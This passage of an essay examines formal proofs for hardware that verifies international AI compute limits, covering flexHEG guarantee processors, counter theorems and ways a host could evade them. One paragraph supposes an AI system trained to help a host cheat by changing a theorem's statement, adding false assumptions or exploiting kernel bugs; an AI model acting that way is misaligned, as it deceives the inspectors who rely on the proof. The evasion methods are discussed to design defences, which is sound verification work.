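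The drawback is that telling all the combinations apart takes four times the magnification, and so up to sixteen times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an AES circuit of about 15,000 gates needs 77 images at the lower magnification, so it would need at most 1,232 at the higher one. That is a reasonable number for a small inspection device, since the Bochum team took 4,225 images of its 65 nm chip.

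However, Sugawara and colleagues used a 180 nm test chip, and Dorschel and colleagues still expect that getting good dopant images of an entire modern chip will be expensive and difficult. This is a strong reason to make a treaty device with an old manufacturing process, even if both sides could afford a newer one.

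## A monitoring chip for AI agreements: the guarantee processor proposal

A device that monitors AI chips has to keep up with some of the fastest hardware in production, whereas a warhead detector can run on an old, slow chip because it only has to count gamma rays. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British government research agency ARIA, proposes such a device. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would let one state show another that, for example, it had trained no AI model with more than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the training.

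### A second processor beside the AI chip

In this design, each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a general-purpose processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can read the data going in and out, keep records and sign statements with a private key. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the key and can also blow tiny fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The parties can have the processor enforce rules, such as blocking training runs above a limit, or only produce evidence that the owner followed them.

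*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* compares several places to put the guarantee processor. A plug-in card could read the AI chip's memory, but an attacker might feed it false data. A stronger version, the Interlock, sits on the chip's data path, so all data entering or leaving the chip passes through it. The network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, already sits on this path, and other manufacturers can supply a replacement. The drawback is that the replacement would have to keep up with modern controllers, which carry up to 800 gigabits per second.

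The host has good reason to worry about an Interlock, since the Interlock sees everything the AI chip sends and receives. A proof that it reveals only the agreed answer would be very useful. Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the processor's logical design, firmware and software may be particularly suitable for checking after someone else has designed them. They consider physical defences much less suitable for formal verification. But the road map in *Technical Options* relies on open designs, inspections and test attacks, and none of its four projects includes a formal proof among its deliverables.

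Little of the hardware exists. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a goal of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. By April 2025 there was one prototype, which measures an AI chip's power use. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still listed flexHEG among mechanisms without working prototypes. In May 2026, the companies Amodo and Lucid Computing and the research organisation RAND were hiring people to build prototype verification systems, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

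### Counting across many chips

AI training is usually measured in floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and similar steps on numbers with a fractional part. One chip's count is a poor measure of a large training run, because the run uses thousands of chips that pass results to each other.

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each message carried only a running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. In the protocol in *Technical Options*, each message instead carries a log with a separate count for every chip that contributed. The receiver keeps the higher count for each chip:

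    A's log before the reply:   A = 2,000
    log that arrives from B:    A = 2,000, B = 1,000
    A's log afterwards:         A = 2,000, B = 1,000  (total 3,000)

For a million chips, such a log takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that AI chips normally exchange.

A host could try to get around a limit on operations per run by saving a half-trained model and later loading it as if it were ordinary training data. The protocol therefore records a fingerprint of all data from outside. The host must show either that an auditor has inspected the data or that the data is at least a certain age, perhaps three months. If each run may use 10^26 operations, a host that wanted to use 10^27 would need ten runs with a three-month wait between them, which would take more than two years.

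### Two theorems about a counter

A simpler device is enough to show what a proof could establish. On each clock cycle, it receives the number of operations the host's chips have just completed. After an agreed number of cycles, T, it shows whether the total exceeded a limit, L. Here h denotes the secret history of counts, and c denotes all other inputs, including the inspector's commands and anything sent through a maintenance port.

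    total(h)   = h1 + h2 + ... + hT
    verdict(h) = "over" if total(h) > L, otherwise "within"

The host needs a confidentiality theorem:

    for all h, h′ and c:
    if    verdict(h) = verdict(h′)
    then  outputs(h, c) = outputs(h′, c) on every clock cycle

The inspector needs a correctness theorem:

    for all h and c:
    the answer shown after cycle T is verdict(h)

The first is the declassification formula again, with the verdict as the only permitted release. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations. Totals of 6×10^23 and 9×10^23 are both within it, so every output wire must carry the same values on every cycle in both cases, including wires that carry error messages or network packets and wires that nobody meant to use. A total of 1.1×10^24 is over the limit, so its outputs may differ from the other two.

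A design can easily break this theorem by accident. In binary, 6×10^23 has 79 digits and 9×10^23 has 80. A device that compared the total with the limit one digit at a time, skipping leading zeros, would finish one cycle sooner for the smaller total, and the proof would fail. The proof would also fail if a light turned red as soon as the total passed the limit. Two hosts that both end up over the limit may pass it in different weeks, so the device must not output anything until the agreed time.

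The size of the counter also matters. An 80-bit counter counts to about 1.21×10^24 and then restarts from 0. After a host performed 1.3×10^24 operations, the counter would read about 9×10^22 and the device would answer "within". Both theorems rule out this design, because totals of 1.1×10^24 and 1.3×10^24 have the same verdict but produce different answers.

Only the correctness theorem rules out a hidden command, such as a code that the host sends through the maintenance port to make every later answer "within". The confidentiality theorem would still hold on a chip with this flaw because, for any given c, the outputs reveal no more than the verdict. The correctness theorem would fail because it covers every possible c, including that code. Information-preserving refinement, the definition that Athalye and colleagues used for Knox, would cover both theorems, with the verdict as the specification's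 only reply.

The counter consists of an adder, a few registers and a comparison, so existing tools should prove both theorems easily. A full guarantee processor is much harder to verify. Ideally, according to *Technical Options*, it would be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 main computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. It also needs hardware for public-key cryptography, a clock and a random number generator. The complete processor proofs by Lau and colleagues, by contrast, cover small in-order cores. One compromise would be to put the counter and the answer in a small verified core and have faster, unverified hardware supply the counts. The host would then also need evidence that the faster hardware has no other way to send data out.

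### Locating the total with twenty questions

The confidentiality theorem permits a serious leak if the inspector may choose a new limit for each answer. The limit then becomes part of c. Each answer reveals only one verdict, so the theorem still holds, but the verdicts add up. Suppose the inspector knows that the total is at most 10^24, and the true figure is 6×10^23:

| Limit the inspector chooses | Answer | Range that remains |
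|---|---|---|
| 5×10^23 | over | 5×10^23 to 10×10^23 |
| 7.5×10^23 | within | 5×10^23 to 7.5×10^23 |
| 6.25×10^23 | within | 5×10^23 to 6.25×10^23 |
| 5.625×10^23 | over | 5.625×10^23 to 6.25×10^23 |

Each answer halves the range, so twenty answers narrow the total to one of 2^20 (1,048,576) ranges, each about 10^18 operations wide. The inspector would know the total to about six digits, and the proof would still be valid.

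Even if the limit is fixed, an inspector who can choose the period or the set of chips can vary the total instead. If the verdict is "within" for the first ten weeks and "over" for the first eleven, the inspector learns that the host passed the limit in the eleventh week. The specification therefore has to fix the limit, the period, the chips and the number of answers. The device also has to keep its count of answers through a power cut, which the PIN module checked by Athalye and colleagues initially failed to do.

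### Outside the theorems

Both theorems start from the wires that carry the counts, so they can't show that the counts are true. A guarantee processor could get the counts from the AI chip's built-in performance counters, from the instructions sent to the chip or from its power use. Ansari considers the built-in counters the weakest choice against a determined adversary, because firmware can reach them and their designers meant them for debugging. *Technical Options* suggests that the guarantee processor also repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations. If it repeats one in 192, a host that misreports 1,000 calculations has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection, provided the host can't predict the sample.

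An accurate count covers only the chips that have a counter. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the separate task of checking that the reported work accounts for the full capacity of the known data centres and that no hidden data centres exist. A host could also train several smaller models, each within the limit, and combine them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect this to work less well than training one large model, but the limit would have to take it into account.

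An inspector who receives the verdict remotely relies on the device's signature. Anyone who obtains the signing key can sign a "within" verdict without running a counter, much as the TEE.fail researchers did with attestation keys. The theorems don't cover how the parties create, store or replace the signing keys.

Updates are another gap, because a new program needs a new proof. In *Technical Options*, a device accepts an update once k of n named parties have signed it. With two rivals and k = 1, either could install a program that leaks or gives false answers. Setting k = 2 seems better for a treaty, since each side can refuse to sign until it has rerun the proof, but either side could then block an urgent repair, and a known flaw might stay in use throughout a dispute.

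The last gap is the specification. Suppose the host's negotiators define an operation as arithmetic on 16-bit numbers. The host could then train with 8-bit numbers and stay within the limit indefinitely, and both theorems would still hold. The inspector's negotiators could similarly add a "diagnostic code" that depends on the total to the permitted outputs. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards during their design. They recommend that rivals explain every design choice to each other. A proof would let the two sides focus that discussion on the specification instead of the whole circuit.

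### One proof, two checkers

Two rivals could share a proof in these steps:

1. They write the specification together, in the language of a proof assistant. It includes the counting rule, the limit, the reporting time and a list of every wire the inspector can observe.
2. Either side, or a contractor, designs the circuit and writes the proof.
3. Each side confirms that the proved theorem is the one they agreed on, lists its unproved assumptions and reruns the checker on its own computer. This computer should be isolated from other systems, because proof files can contain programs that run during checking.
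4. Each side uses its own equivalence checker to compare the proved RTL with the netlist that goes to the factory.
5. The inspector takes apart a random sample of the finished chips to look for substitutions.

Neither side has to trust the other's checker, because a proof assistant's kernel is small enough for a separate team to write its own from the published rules of the logic. To pass both checkers, a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw that both kernels share.

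The host can publish the counter's design without revealing its own secrets, because those are in the counter's inputs. For similar reasons, *Technical Options* favours a dedicated guarantee processor, since its designers can release every detail of it without exposing the AI chip's trade secrets.

For states that can't cooperate on a design, Aarne and Petrie suggest instead that each bloc build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They estimate that duplication might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

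Duplication offers some protection against a rigged chip, which a proof about the design can't provide. But either side could deliberately lock the device by making its own processor disagree. Proofs would make such disputes easier to investigate. If both designs were proven to give the same answer at the same time, a mismatch would point to a faulty or altered chip, or to a false assumption behind the proofs, rather than to an unintended difference between the designs.

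### What a proof costs now

AI systems have already reduced the labour of writing hardware proofs, as they did for Lee and Kang's multicore processor and Hickey's small chip. Verifying the counter would be a modest task compared with verifying either.

A proof that takes little effort is useful only if it covers the properties the parties need. For example, a proof that a program can't crash with a memory error doesn't show that the program computes the right results or avoids leaking secrets through its timing.

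The rest of the project would require more resources than the proof. *Technical Options* estimates that designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years and a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms of this kind, and widespread deployment would take another four years. Even a laborious proof could be finished while the hardware was still in development.

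An inspector doesn't need to know who or what wrote the proof. Even an AI system trained to help the host cheat could not make a sound kernel accept an invalid step. It would have to change the theorem's statement, add a false assumption or exploit a bug in the kernel. The parties can guard against these attacks by writing the statement before the AI system starts work, reviewing the list of assumptions and checking the proof with a second kernel.

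Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems developing the software for flexHEG, and other AI systems scrutinising it with at least as much computing power. A kernel can do part of that scrutiny more reliably, because it accepts only valid proof steps. AI systems may find loopholes in the specification, but the two governments still have to decide what they meant to agree on.

### How much to rely on proof

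David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, makes the most optimistic case for proof. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) cites HACMS, a project that the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017. Dalrymple believes it showed that people can build software completely free of exploitable bugs. Attackers and defenders are usually in a race, which a correct proof ends by leaving attackers no exploitable bugs to find. Dalrymple expects AI to greatly reduce the work needed for such proofs, although verifying something like Nvidia's drivers would still take a great deal.

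HACMS is good evidence that verified software can be practical, but "completely free" is true only relative to a specification and an accurate model of the hardware. Sancus also had a proof, but both its specification and its hardware model proved inadequate.

Dalrymple is less certain about physical attacks. The talk suggests that designers should be able to list every way information can cross an enclosure's surface and mask each one with noise. But the American and Russian warhead laboratories rejected a noise transmitter because the inspector would have had to trust it. A proof also cannot show that such a list is complete.

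In the original flexHEG concept, which was more ambitious than the current one, chips with bug-free software would enforce agreed rules by themselves and report to nobody. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't observe a user's intentions, and nobody can yet define a "safe" model precisely enough for a chip to check. They also doubt that anyone could justify trusting a device that much before it had been widely used, so they expect occasional physical inspections.

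Frequent rule changes would make a proof even harder. Dalrymple wants the authorities to be able to update the rules as often as every ten minutes. Two rivals could hardly review a new specification that quickly, so the proof would have to cover every permitted rule in advance. Petrie and colleagues point out that this requires a formal definition of things like "backdoor", and they don't expect early versions to have one. A fixed compute limit avoids the problem because it needs only addition and a comparison.

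To avoid depending on any single device, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the AI chips, network taps such as flexHEG, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer missed half of all violations independently of the others, all six would miss one in 64. The real miss rate would probably be higher, because a state that controls the data centre and its staff could defeat several layers at once.

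They expect that people will be able to circumvent the chip and device layers until researchers solve a list of problems. One is checking whether a scanned chip layout matches its source code, since a proof about the design doesn't show that the manufactured chip matches it. The layers that rely on people could start with much less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Others also favour simpler methods for now. Ansari cites Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who found no technological obstacle to regular data-centre inspections but gave on-chip mechanisms a low readiness rating. Ansari's own taxonomy of 20 mechanisms classes inspections, cloud billing records and coarse power monitoring as already deployable. It classes on-chip counting, flexHEG and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained as still requiring research,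 and these are among the mechanisms that a treaty would need most.

Ansari thinks the hardware need not be tamper-proof and that it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, because even a state could not economically open and modify thousands of chips one by one. This argument is persuasive for a counter that inspectors visit, but less so for signed verdicts sent remotely, because TEE.fail showed that an attacker can use a key from one machine to attest to work done on another.

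At the May 2026 workshop, Adam Chlipala, one of Granite's designers, discussed how cheaper formal verification could help eliminate vulnerabilities in software and hardware. But *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that statements from trusted hardware inside an adversary's data centre are unlikely to be enough on their own against a state. It describes outside measurements, such as power use, as likely to be harder to manipulate in some ways.

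Proof could also be useful for those measurements, because a detailed power reading may reveal more about the host's work than the parties agreed to release. The sensor's processor would therefore need its own proofs of confidentiality and correctness. This processor would handle far less data than an Interlock, so it could probably use a small verified core, made with an old manufacturing process that inspectors can examine.
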